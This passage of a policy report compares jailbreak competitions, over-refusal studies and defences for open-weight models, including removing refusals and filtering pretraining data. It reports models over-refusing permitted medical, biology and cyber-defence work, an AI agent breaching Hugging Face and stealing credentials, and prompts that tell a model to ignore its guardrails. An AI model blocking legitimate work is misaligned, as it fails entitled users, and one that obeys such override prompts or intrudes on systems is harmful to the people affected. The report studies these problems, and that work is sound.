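Some smaller studies have tried to address filters more directly. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's own service, which had an active filter, with a copy of the official weights on another company's servers, which didn't. In principle, this could show how much protection a customer loses by leaving Moonshot's service. However, reasoning was also on in the first setup and off in the second, so any difference between them could come from the filter, the reasoning or something else about the hosting.

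A July 2026 study by Ubicloud, a cloud company, calculated the model's score without the prompts that a provider had blocked. This changes what the score means. Suppose a filter blocks 60 of 100 harmful prompts, and the model answers four of the remaining 40. The service gave a harmful answer to 4% of all the prompts, but to 10% of those that reached the model. Neither figure shows how the model would have done without the filter, because nobody knows how it would have answered the other 60.

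Ubicloud found that leading open-weight models could match Claude Opus 4.8 on standard safety benchmarks but fell behind when an AI agent adapted its attacks to each model's weaknesses. Ubicloud also promotes adding a guardrail layer in the study, so the finding calls for some caution, but it is plausible given how differently GLM-5.2 did on malicious requests and exploit tasks.

Some closed services are also easy to break, even with filters. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also from FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in the latter two, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.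 A business therefore can't tell how well a model is protected just from whether it is closed or open-weight.

### Gray Swan's human attackers

Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people win prizes for breaking models. Participants don't know which model they are attacking. In a challenge that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages led to a break. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was broken least often, in 0.3% of attempts, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL most often, in 11.4%.

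Nemotron comes from Nvidia, one of the richest companies in the world, so a lack of money isn't the only reason a model can be easy to break.

These rates are not comparable with Arena's, even though both are percentages of attempts. Gray Swan counts every message a person sends as an attempt, so a twenty-message conversation that succeeds only on the last message has a break rate of 5%. The attackers also learn as they go. Only 1,179 participants broke anything, but they averaged 133 breaks each, presumably because people reused attacks that worked.

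Gray Swan also runs its own attacks on 54 models to test their safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. The newest results are all for closed models. Single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%.

An older challenge did include a startup's open-weight model, Cohere's Command R. In spring 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models working as agents, and succeeded 62,000 times. Command R ranked 11th, in the middle of the results that Gray Swan (2025) published. That is reasonable for an older model from a fairly small company, but it is weak evidence about Cohere's current models.

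### Which results can be compared?

The tests differ in almost every part of their design.

| Test | Requests | Pressure on the model | Scoring | Models and filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 735 from real users, on cyberattacks, scams and privacy | Five separate runs | Other models judge whether it helped | Open-weight agents in an offline sandbox |
| Scale AI | 1,849 written by people, on cyber misuse | 20 tactics, one message each | A language model judges whether the reply is offensive and specific | Closed models through hosted services, and at least one open-weight model |
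| Artificial Analysis | Harmful and harmless requests from five evaluations | Common adversarial techniques in one evaluation | Refusals and harmless answers combined, with more weight on refusals | Open models without classifiers, closed ones through their makers' services |
| Gray Swan's November challenge | Participants' own attacks | People competing for prizes | Breaks per message | 24 ranked models, anonymous to participants |
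| CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment | 30 malicious cyber requests, biology questions and 10 exploit tasks | Plain requests, then public jailbreaks; exploit tasks run for up to 300 steps | Graders judge compliance and detail; steps before a refusal or block on exploit tasks | Chinese models without added filters, US models with them |

A model's HarmBench scores could differ widely depending on how the test is run. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, originally applied 16 attack methods to its prompts and used its own classifier to judge the replies. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page instead uses results from a Stanford leaderboard, where each harmful behavior is requested directly and a different judge scores the replies.

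The most reliable comparisons are between models in the same test under the same conditions. Arena's ranking allows such comparisons, as does CAISI's biology test for the Chinese models it included. Arena's ranking is stronger evidence about startups because it covers more models and far more requests. Its results show that a startup's open-weight model need not be lightly moderated. Models from Thinking Machines and Moonshot helped at rates well below the group's average, while MiniMax's model helped in nearly half of its runs.

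It seems fairly clear that a determined attacker can get more from a typical open-weight model than from the best-protected closed services. Scale's and CAISI's results both point that way, and the attacker can always run an open-weight model without a host's filters. But these results aren't a sound basis for estimating how much worse startups are at refusal training, because the tests don't separate the effects of training from those of filtering.

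Arena used only requests that a model should refuse, so its ranking doesn't show whether Inkling 2 Small also refuses legitimate requests.

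## What do refusals cost people with legitimate work to do?

Supporters of lighter defaults complain most that refusals block legitimate work. This now seems to be a small problem for ordinary questions, but it can still be a large one in biology, medicine and computer security, where harmless and harmful requests often use the same words.

Mistral markets Large 4, the open-weight model it released in October 2026, as refusing malicious requests without hindering defenders. The company's figures are promising, but nobody else seems to have checked the ones on refusals.

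### How testers measure over-refusal

Over-refusal tests use prompts that sound dangerous but have a safe answer. For example, a small shop owner asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A good answer helps the owner while telling a thief very little.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, found a way to produce such prompts in bulk:

1. A language model writes harmful prompts in ten categories, such as violence and privacy.
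2. The same model rewrites each one as five prompts that should be harmless. A prompt about killing someone might become a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play.
3. Three other models vote on whether each new prompt is safe, and the researchers keep those that win a majority.

The process produced 80,000 prompts. Its first two steps used one of Mistral's models, because a model like GPT-4 wouldn't write the harmful prompts. Safety research is therefore one kind of legitimate work that benefits from light moderation.

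Cui and colleagues tested 32 models from 2023 and 2024 on about 1,000 of the hardest harmless prompts and 600 harmful ones. Models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Claude models refused the most prompts of both kinds, while Mistral models accepted most of them.

This looks very different from the near-zero correlation in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, but the two studies used different models and prompts. At least three leading models had already refused each of OR-Bench's hard prompts, so these prompts are close to the line between harmless and harmful. A cautious model will probably refuse prompts on both sides of that line.

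Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets in August 2026, and found that the classic over-refusal sets had become too easy, with scores close to saturation. The refusals that remained depended heavily on the form of the request. Jordan took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests every time. An explanation is useful to a student but doesn't help someone who needs the code.

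### Biology and medicine

Refusals can be a much bigger problem for specialists. In May 2026, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on protein design for *RefusalBench*, which is unrelated to Nous Research's test of the same name. They wrote prompts in sets of three that describe the same task but change the target. In one set, the researcher wants a protein that binds tightly to a human protein, then to one from the tuberculosis bacterium, then to a bacterial toxin. Another 15 prompts ask for plainly harmful help with no medical or defensive purpose.

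The table shows the percentage of responses that were refusals for eight of the models.

| Model | Benign target | Borderline target | Dual-use target | Plainly harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 97.0 | 95.3 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 96.2 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 51.9 | 87.7 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 91.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 3.8 | 2.6 | 17.0 | 96.0 |
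| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 54.0 | 81.7 | 100 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 6.8 | 89.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Mistral Large 3 would have been very convenient for a biologist, but it refused only one of 75 plainly harmful requests. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from a startup, was nearly useless for a biologist's work.

Weidener and colleagues rate Grok 4.20 highest because its refusal rate rises most between benign and dual-use targets. But their dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, and a protein that binds a toxin might be a step towards an antidote. Anyone who thinks a model should help with that research would prefer Gemini or Nemotron, which refused almost no benign requests and about 90% or more of the plainly harmful ones. Nemotron's weights are open, so an open-weight model can refuse fairly narrowly, at least when people state their purpose openly.

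Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign requests more than twice as often as Opus 4.6. Both refused every dual-use request, so the added strictness didn't improve the results there. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals cited safety policy, which Weidener and colleagues think points to a filter that uses a few standard responses. They caution that their results describe Anthropic's service rather than its models' weights.

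Models can also refuse legitimate medical questions. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, gave Anthropic's model 1,122 lists of patients' symptoms and asked for the ten most likely rare diseases in each case. Claude Fable 5 refused 99.4% of these requests, while two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused none.

Fable 5 also refused 17.4% of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. It got 79.7% of the whole exam right, counting refusals as wrong, and 96.6% of the questions it answered. When the researchers removed the clinical role from the prompt and retried the rare-disease cases the model had refused, it still refused 90.7% of them.

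According to Anthropic's release documentation, an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over when a filter blocks a request to Fable 5. Okonkwo and colleagues saw no sign of this in 1,945 refusals through the API. Customers could still send the question to Opus 4.8 themselves, but they would have to build that workaround and would lose the better model. Anthropic may have adjusted its filters since these tests.

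A broad filter may still provide a benefit that these studies don't measure, because they used plain requests rather than attacks. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, Fable 5 resisted attacks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose refusals look well judged in the table above, was easy to break. Two models can't establish a general rule, but resisting people who disguise what they want may require some over-refusal.

### Defenders who sound like attackers

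People who remove malware and people who write it both have to ask how it hides. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests that students made to language models while defending live computer systems in a US college competition. Every request was legitimate, and the models refused 12.2% of them.

The refusal rate was much higher for some of the most important jobs. Models refused 43.8% of requests about making a system harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. They refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts.

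Explaining that the work was authorised seemed to make refusals more likely. Models refused 21.8% of the prompts in which students said something like "I'm on the blue team", the usual name for defenders. When the researchers removed those statements without changing the tasks, the rate fell to 13.7%. Attackers often make such claims falsely, so models may have learned to associate them with misuse.

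Campbell and colleagues counted vague, generic advice as a refusal, which raises the total. The models they tested date from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The study covered only the defenders' requests, so it doesn't measure how much a more permissive model would have helped attackers.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. Several people have cited the incident as proof that guardrails hurt defenders, and the company's account mostly supports that claim.

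According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. It left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face first tried using leading models, through commercial services, to reconstruct what had happened and separate real damage from decoys. The requests included large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' guardrails blocked them.

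The company switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials had to leave the company's systems.

Hugging Face didn't name the models that blocked it. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and says they refused much of the work. She also reports that the attack came from OpenAI models during testing, which Hugging Face didn't know when it published its account.

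In the student competition, models refused no requests about analysing logs. But Hugging Face's logs were full of working attack commands, so a low refusal rate on routine security questions may be a poor guide to how often models refuse in a real emergency.

*when guardrails go wrong*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, credits the defence during the breach to an open model "not hobbled by excessive guardrails". Hugging Face was more cautious, writing that the experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident.

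Hugging Face's reading seems better. It needed a model that would read attack data, and the one it found, GLM-5.2, still had some limits. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests. Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost to the blocked requests, but a company without the hardware or staff to run GLM-5.2 would presumably have lost far more.

People who switch to an open-weight model also give up some capability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. People with legitimate work to do can accept a four-month lag much more easily than a refusal.

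### The release of Mistral Large 4

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, on 6 October 2026. It was at first available only through Mistral's own service. Mistral said that until it released the weights, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities would test the same model "with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities"; everyone else got the more moderated version.

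In the announcement, Mistral said Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test that asks a model to reproduce a real flaw in open-source software and then fix it. By its account, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused. Defenders often have to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it, so these refusals hinder their work.

But the comparison doesn't show that Large 4 is more skilled, because a near-zero score caused by refusals doesn't measure what Opus 5.5 or Astra can do. Mistral also doesn't say whether it got the 82% with the public version or the one with reduced moderation.

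Mistral released the weights of Large 4 on 29 October, after three more weeks of training that rewarded the model for doing well on tasks. It then reported how often Large 4 and other open-weight models refuse malicious cyber requests.

| Model | Malicious cyber requests refused |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4, released weights | 96.6% |
| Mistral Large 4, preview | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% |
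| Gemma 4 31B | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51% |

Mistral credits the model's "built-in guardrails". This is a big change for the company, which released Mistral 7B without any moderation mechanism. Its Large 3 also refused almost nothing in the biology test in May. The new figure covers only cyber requests, though, so it doesn't show whether Large 4 is also stricter about biology or child safety.

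### What the 96.6% measures

The figure is an average over the cyber-related prompts in three public benchmarks. JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT consist of harmful requests in plain text. AgentHarm consists of requests to carry out harmful, multi-step tasks using tools.

Mistral doesn't report how many prompts it used, who judged the responses or whether it tried any jailbreaks. The number of prompts could be small, since only ten of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests are about malware and hacking. The lead over Kimi K3 might therefore reflect only a few prompts, though the gap with DeepSeek is probably too large for that. All three benchmarks have been public since 2024, so any of these developers could have trained on them, deliberately or not.

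Mistral doesn't report how often Large 4 refuses harmless requests, which it would also need to do to support a claim that the model refuses narrowly. The company could easily have measured this, because JailbreakBench includes harmless prompts too. Instead, it says that Large 4 handles legitimate security work "without unnecessary refusals" and cites a score of 51% on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which tests whether models can find, reproduce and fix flaws. The other 49% could include refusals as well as failures of skill.

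If the preview scored 82% on the reproduce-and-fix test, it refused at most 18% of those tasks. If the same version also refused 95% of malicious requests, it could clearly distinguish between the two kinds of request.

That is a real achievement, but it may be easy to get around. The benchmark requests mostly make their harmful purpose obvious, while a request to reproduce and fix a flaw sounds like defence. Similarly, GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's exploit-building tasks. An attacker who leaves out the purpose could get the same help from either model. This kind of narrow refusal spares defenders a lot of trouble and stops the least careful attackers.

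Outside tests of the released weights have so far measured the model's skill. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis's revised tests support Mistral's claims about cybersecurity but show weaknesses in programming. Orange Cyberdefense, a French security company, plans to test the model in depth. The consultancy Booz Allen says in Mistral's announcement that Large 4 found flaws in source code about as reliably as other leading models.

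Mistral's marketing slightly overstates even Large 4's skill. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that the model was "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding". But in Mistral's own chart of the Cyber Index, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 57% and MiMo-V2.6-Pro 56%, both ahead of Large 4.

No outside group appears to have published a refusal rate for the released weights. Anyone with enough hardware could measure one, ideally by testing harmless security requests as well as malicious ones. Hardware may be the obstacle. Ortiz (2026) writes in *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in* that a model of this size could be impractical for some universities to run.

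### Vetted access as another remedy

A defender and an attacker can send the same request, so training can't teach a model to tell them apart reliably from the text alone. With vetted access, the developer checks who a customer is and what work they do, then loosens the safeguards for that customer's account. Mistral did this for its partners during the preview, and developers of closed models can do it too.

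This approach fits the evidence on refusals well. The student defenders who said in the prompt that they were authorised were refused more often, but an account setting doesn't rely on claims made in the prompt. And if many of Anthropic's refusals come from a filter, as Weidener and colleagues suspect, the company could relax the filter for approved biologists without retraining the model. Approved users would get the strongest closed models, and the developer could keep monitoring their accounts for misuse.

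Vetting has to happen before an emergency, however. The intruder at Hugging Face moved through the company's systems over a weekend, when a new application might have sat unread. Vetting probably also favours large, well-known organisations over a small hospital with one overworked administrator. Vetted organisations still have to send attack data, perhaps including live credentials, to another company.

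Users can also lose access to a model entirely. In June 2026, a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks, Nolan reports. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, told Ortiz that it is too risky for defenders to rely on a model that "might disappear one day, or might be too limited."

Open weights address Lample's worry about losing access to a model, because nobody can withdraw a copy that a company has already downloaded. But a downloaded model with strict refusal training may still refuse to read an attack log, so open weights don't automatically address his worry about refusals. Only that second worry is a reason for lighter defaults, and vetted access can address it without loosening the model's guardrails for everyone.

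An open-weight developer can vet users only until it publishes the weights. For about three weeks, Mistral controlled who got reduced moderation. After the release, anyone with the hardware could run Large 4 without applying to Mistral.

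## Do built-in refusals matter if users of open weights can remove them?

Anyone who downloads Mistral Large 4 can remove the refusals that Mistral trained into it. Those refusals may also get in the way of people with legitimate work to do, so it is fair to ask what a developer gains by putting them there. The case for not bothering goes like this:

1. Anyone who has a model's weights can alter them.
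2. Altering them is cheap.
3. People who are determined to cause harm will do it, or will download a copy that someone else has altered.
4. Refusal training on an open-weight model therefore prevents very little harm.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people can modify open-weight models arbitrarily and use them without oversight. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200.

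Good evidence also shows that determined people remove guardrails, at least from image generators. Altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. For language models, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. In *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, the US broadcaster NPR reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing.

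Most people who want an uncensored model can download one instead of making it. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original uncensored models uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies that run more easily on ordinary computers. Taking down an original does little to limit access once other accounts have copied it.

The first three claims are largely true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them because it assumes that nearly all harm comes from people who are determined and know where to look.

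### People who never alter a model

Sokhansanj sent unsafe prompts to 20 altered models, which complied 80.0% of the time on average. Unaltered models complied 19.2% of the time. Trained refusals therefore make a large difference when people run the unaltered models.

Many people who run the unmodified model are careless rather than malicious. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 servers in 130 countries that exposed a language model to the public internet (The Hacker News, 2026). The hosting program accepts connections only from the owner's computer unless the owner changes a setting. Nobody monitors these servers the way a large AI company monitors its accounts, so a model's own refusals may be the only guardrail a stranger encounters.

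The most common models on the servers SentinelLABS studied came from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2 families. At least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, had a standard system prompt telling the model to ignore its guardrails. The true number is probably higher because the researchers could see only some of the prompts. They also don't say how many servers ran altered weights, and an altered Llama model might still count as Llama. The figures are consistent with most owners keeping the defaults, but don't prove it.

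A child using a homework app can't alter the model behind it and probably doesn't know which model it is. The company that built the app arguably should have added a filter, but if it didn't, the model's training is the child's only protection.

Harmful output can also reach people who never asked for it. A model with no safety training might bring up suicide methods to someone who only said they felt hopeless. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism consortium, told NPR that some altered models respond to bomb plans with bubbly encouragement. Hunter worries about what this could do to a person with no other social connections.

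An attacker who hijacks an agent on somebody else's computer can't remove refusals from the model's weights. A model that declines plainly harmful instructions therefore gives its owner some protection, though resisting hidden instructions probably needs separate training. Nearly half of the servers SentinelLABS found advertised the ability to use tools, so a hijacked model could take actions as well as write text.

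### Do small obstacles stop anyone?

Suppose a teenager asks for bomb instructions on impulse and the model refuses. To get an answer, the teenager has to learn that versions without refusals exist, choose one and install it, which might take an hour. Some people would do it and others would lose interest, but nobody seems to have measured how many would give up.

Counts from 10a Labs are indirect evidence that the difficulty of removing refusals had been holding some people back. For 22 months, people published about 89 new uncensored models a month. In November 2025 a new tool made them much easier to produce, and over the next four and a half months the rate rose to about 338 a month. The number of people or groups producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

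Apps built on uncensored models show a similar pattern. Their growth sped up in mid-2025, months before the new tool appeared and around when ready-made copies became easier to install. Documentation for 43% of the apps refers to a popular one-command installer, while documentation for 14% refers to direct downloads from Hugging Face. This evidence is about timing and doesn't come from an experiment, so something else may have contributed to the growth.

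The same evidence shows that built-in refusals are becoming a less reliable obstacle to misuse. Refusals in an open-weight model probably deterred more casual misuse in 2023 than they do now.

### How many people use altered models?

Nobody knows whether built-in refusals matter when users can remove them, because a model running on a personal computer doesn't send usage data to its developer. Researchers have to count uploads, downloads and apps instead of users.

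Uploads are the easiest to count. Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories of altered models on Hugging Face, and 10a Labs found 12,360, including a small number of datasets. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified about 11,000 models. Since *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers 851,000 models on the site up to August 2025, altered ones probably make up a little over 1% of the total. But this percentage counts a model nobody has downloaded the same as one that millions use.

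Downloads would be more informative, but *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which covers 2.2 billion of them, doesn't separate altered models from originals. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reproduces a breakdown in which a group labelled "users" accounts for 13.9% of downloads. If these are models that individuals uploaded, many will be harmless adaptations, such as a model tuned to write better Portuguese. Organisations upload altered models too, so the share of downloads that go to models with their refusals removed could also exceed 13.9%.

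Even a perfect download count would not show how many people use a model. Sokhansanj points out that Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per person, and that someone who rents a fresh cloud machine each day may download the same model every day. A single download can also run an app that thousands of people use.

Altered models seem to be rare on commercial services. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many companies. This count doesn't measure how much people used each model.

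10a Labs found 1,643 apps on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. A language model classed 25% of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, in a single pass that no human checked for accuracy. The Dolphin family powered 30% of the apps, so a good part of this activity relies on startup-style releases that their makers designed to refuse little.

Even without a real figure for users, a hypothetical example can show how much the answer matters. Suppose people send 1,000 harmful requests to an open-weight model and its altered copies, and the original and altered versions comply at Sokhansanj's average rates for each. Assume that without the developer's refusal training, every copy would comply 80% of the time, giving 800 harmful answers.

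| Share of harmful requests sent to altered copies | Harmful answers per 1,000 requests | Reduction due to refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 253 | 68% |
| 50% | 496 | 38% |
| 90% | 739 | 8% |

Refusal training prevents many harmful answers in the first row and very few in the last. Even if half of all harmful requests go to copies with the refusals removed, the training prevents more than a third of the harmful answers.

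However, the table counts every harmful answer as equally bad, an assumption that favors refusals. A hundred people who get a nasty joke may do less damage than one who gets competent help with a weapon. If the most dangerous people are also the most likely to use altered copies, refusals will reduce serious harm much less than they reduce harmful answers.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

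For the most serious harms, a developer should assume that somebody will remove the refusals, and should test what the model can do without them. OpenAI ran this kind of test on gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual practice of reporting refusal rates has a key flaw, because it covers only the version that the developer releases.

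OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure computing budget, who still couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing. It then refused almost no unsafe prompts and kept its general abilities.

They then trained the model to be more capable in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used specialist data and taught it to use a web browser better. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles from public competitions and kept a harder, professional set for the final test.

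The researchers compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get from it.

A refusal can hide much of what a model is able to do. On a biology test that requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused, while the maliciously trained version beat the researchers' approximate baseline for human experts. That version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

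The altered gpt-oss beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point. On four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with browsing. The researchers concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models but would not advance them significantly.

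Cybersecurity training had much less effect. The original model never refused in these tests, so the training had no refusals to remove, and the altered version still scored below o3. Without hints, neither could get through any of the researchers' simulated networks.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" capability in either area. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The findings contributed to the decision to release.

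Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival open models the same malicious training, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a real attacker might get more out of the model than they did. They also warn that a series of releases could together reach a dangerous level even if each one adds only a little.

OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss is a good example for other developers, but it is weak support for refusal training. OpenAI removed the refusals at the start, so its reassurance came from the limits of what the model could do. That reassurance stops holding as open models become more capable. In a different test in July 2026, Kimi K3 completed one full attack on a simulated company network, which suggests that a worst-case study of a leading open model would now start from a much more capable system.

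A small startup couldn't easily copy the full study, but it could run a simpler version. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, so testing a model with those two changes would reveal a good part of the danger. The Singapore Consensus also calls for developers to test open models under malicious fine-tuning.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

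Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous information it has already learned. Developers can instead try to prevent the model from learning that information by removing it from the pretraining data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering training data by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They searched the training text for terms linked to biological threats. The stricter version removed every document with at least two such terms, or about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones.

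The filtered models did much worse on questions about weapons-related biology, which were harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, but no worse on unrelated subjects. When the researchers tried to teach the missing material back, the models resisted as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, or fragments of text. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

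Filtering also held up when the researchers fine-tuned their models on ordinary encyclopedia text. The filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge, while safeguards added after pretraining quickly stopped working. A careless deployer might likewise weaken a model's protections without noticing by fine-tuning it on company documents.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information if it is in the prompt or the model finds it through a search tool. Adding a second safeguard after pretraining helped with this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering does little to reduce toxicity or willingness to comply because these tendencies, unlike scientific facts, don't depend on precise knowledge from a small set of documents.

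In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested how durable filtering is by removing individual medical words and phrases, rather than whole documents, from training data. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, learned about as much medicine as an unfiltered model would with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Undoing the filtering took 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing a leading method for removing knowledge after pretraining.

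Rathi and Radford also found that filtering training data needn't interfere with refusals. When they trained their models to decline medical questions, the one whose data had individual words removed learned to do so better than an unfiltered model. The one whose data had whole documents removed learned badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, so a crude filter could add to over-refusal.

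In October, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) reported much less encouraging results in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They removed viral proteins from the training data of specialised biology models. Filtering hurt performance on viral proteins, but restoring that performance cost at most about $80 in computing, even for the largest model. They estimate that someone who already had suitable data could undo the filter in *Deep Ignorance* for under $100.

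Getting the data may be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues note that their fine-tuning dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, even though the material was fairly harmless. An expert group might be able to build a similar dataset, but a lone amateur probably couldn't. A filter gives much less protection when the removed material is easy to find, as protein sequences often are.

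In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to strengthen filtering by regularly training the model to get worse at predicting medical text during pretraining. At about one billion parameters, undoing the result took 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering alone, but that was still only 2.1 million tokens, or about 0.01% of the pretraining amount. The test measured how well the model predicted medical text, so the figure isn't comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*.

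Mild filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without the same cuts.

Filtering the training data used less than 1% of the computing in *Deep Ignorance*, so cost shouldn't stop a startup that pretrains its own models. Startups that adapt other companies' models, as the makers of Hermes and Dolphin do, have to accept whatever those companies left in. Filtering also removes knowledge that legitimate biologists could use, and they can't regain access to it by explaining who they are.

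### Which harms can refusal training reduce?

Refusal training can plausibly reduce harm when the model is unaltered and the person using it won't look for another one. Examples include impulsive requests for dangerous instructions, conversations with people at risk of self-harm, and harmful answers from a children's app whose maker forgot to add a filter. It may also limit what strangers can do with an exposed server or a hijacked agent. Most people in these cases have no reason or ability to alter the weights, but there are no good estimates of how much harm refusal training prevents in any of them.

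Built-in refusals can do much less about organised fraud, or about offenders who produce abuse material in quantity. These people use a model repeatedly, so an hour spent finding a copy with the refusals removed is worth their time. Refusals are weak protection against skilled hackers even when the weights are unaltered, because a hacker can often describe an attack as security testing.

Refusals are least useful against a group trying to build a weapon that could kill thousands of people. AI developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. One successful attack would be a disaster even if 99% of users kept the original model. Filtering the training data may delay such a group, especially if it lacks expertise. If a model is still dangerous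 after users remove its refusals and restore the filtered knowledge, the developer's only dependable safeguard is to keep the weights private.

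## Should the companies that deploy a model be the ones to add the safeguards?

Arthur Mensch of Mistral has argued since 2023 that the companies deploying a model should add the safeguards, and for many products he has a good case. A hospital, for example, knows better than any model developer what its chatbot should discuss. But the argument is weak for harmful outputs that no legitimate product needs, such as child sexual exploitation material, and it fails when the deployer is also the person misusing the model.

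### Mensch's argument

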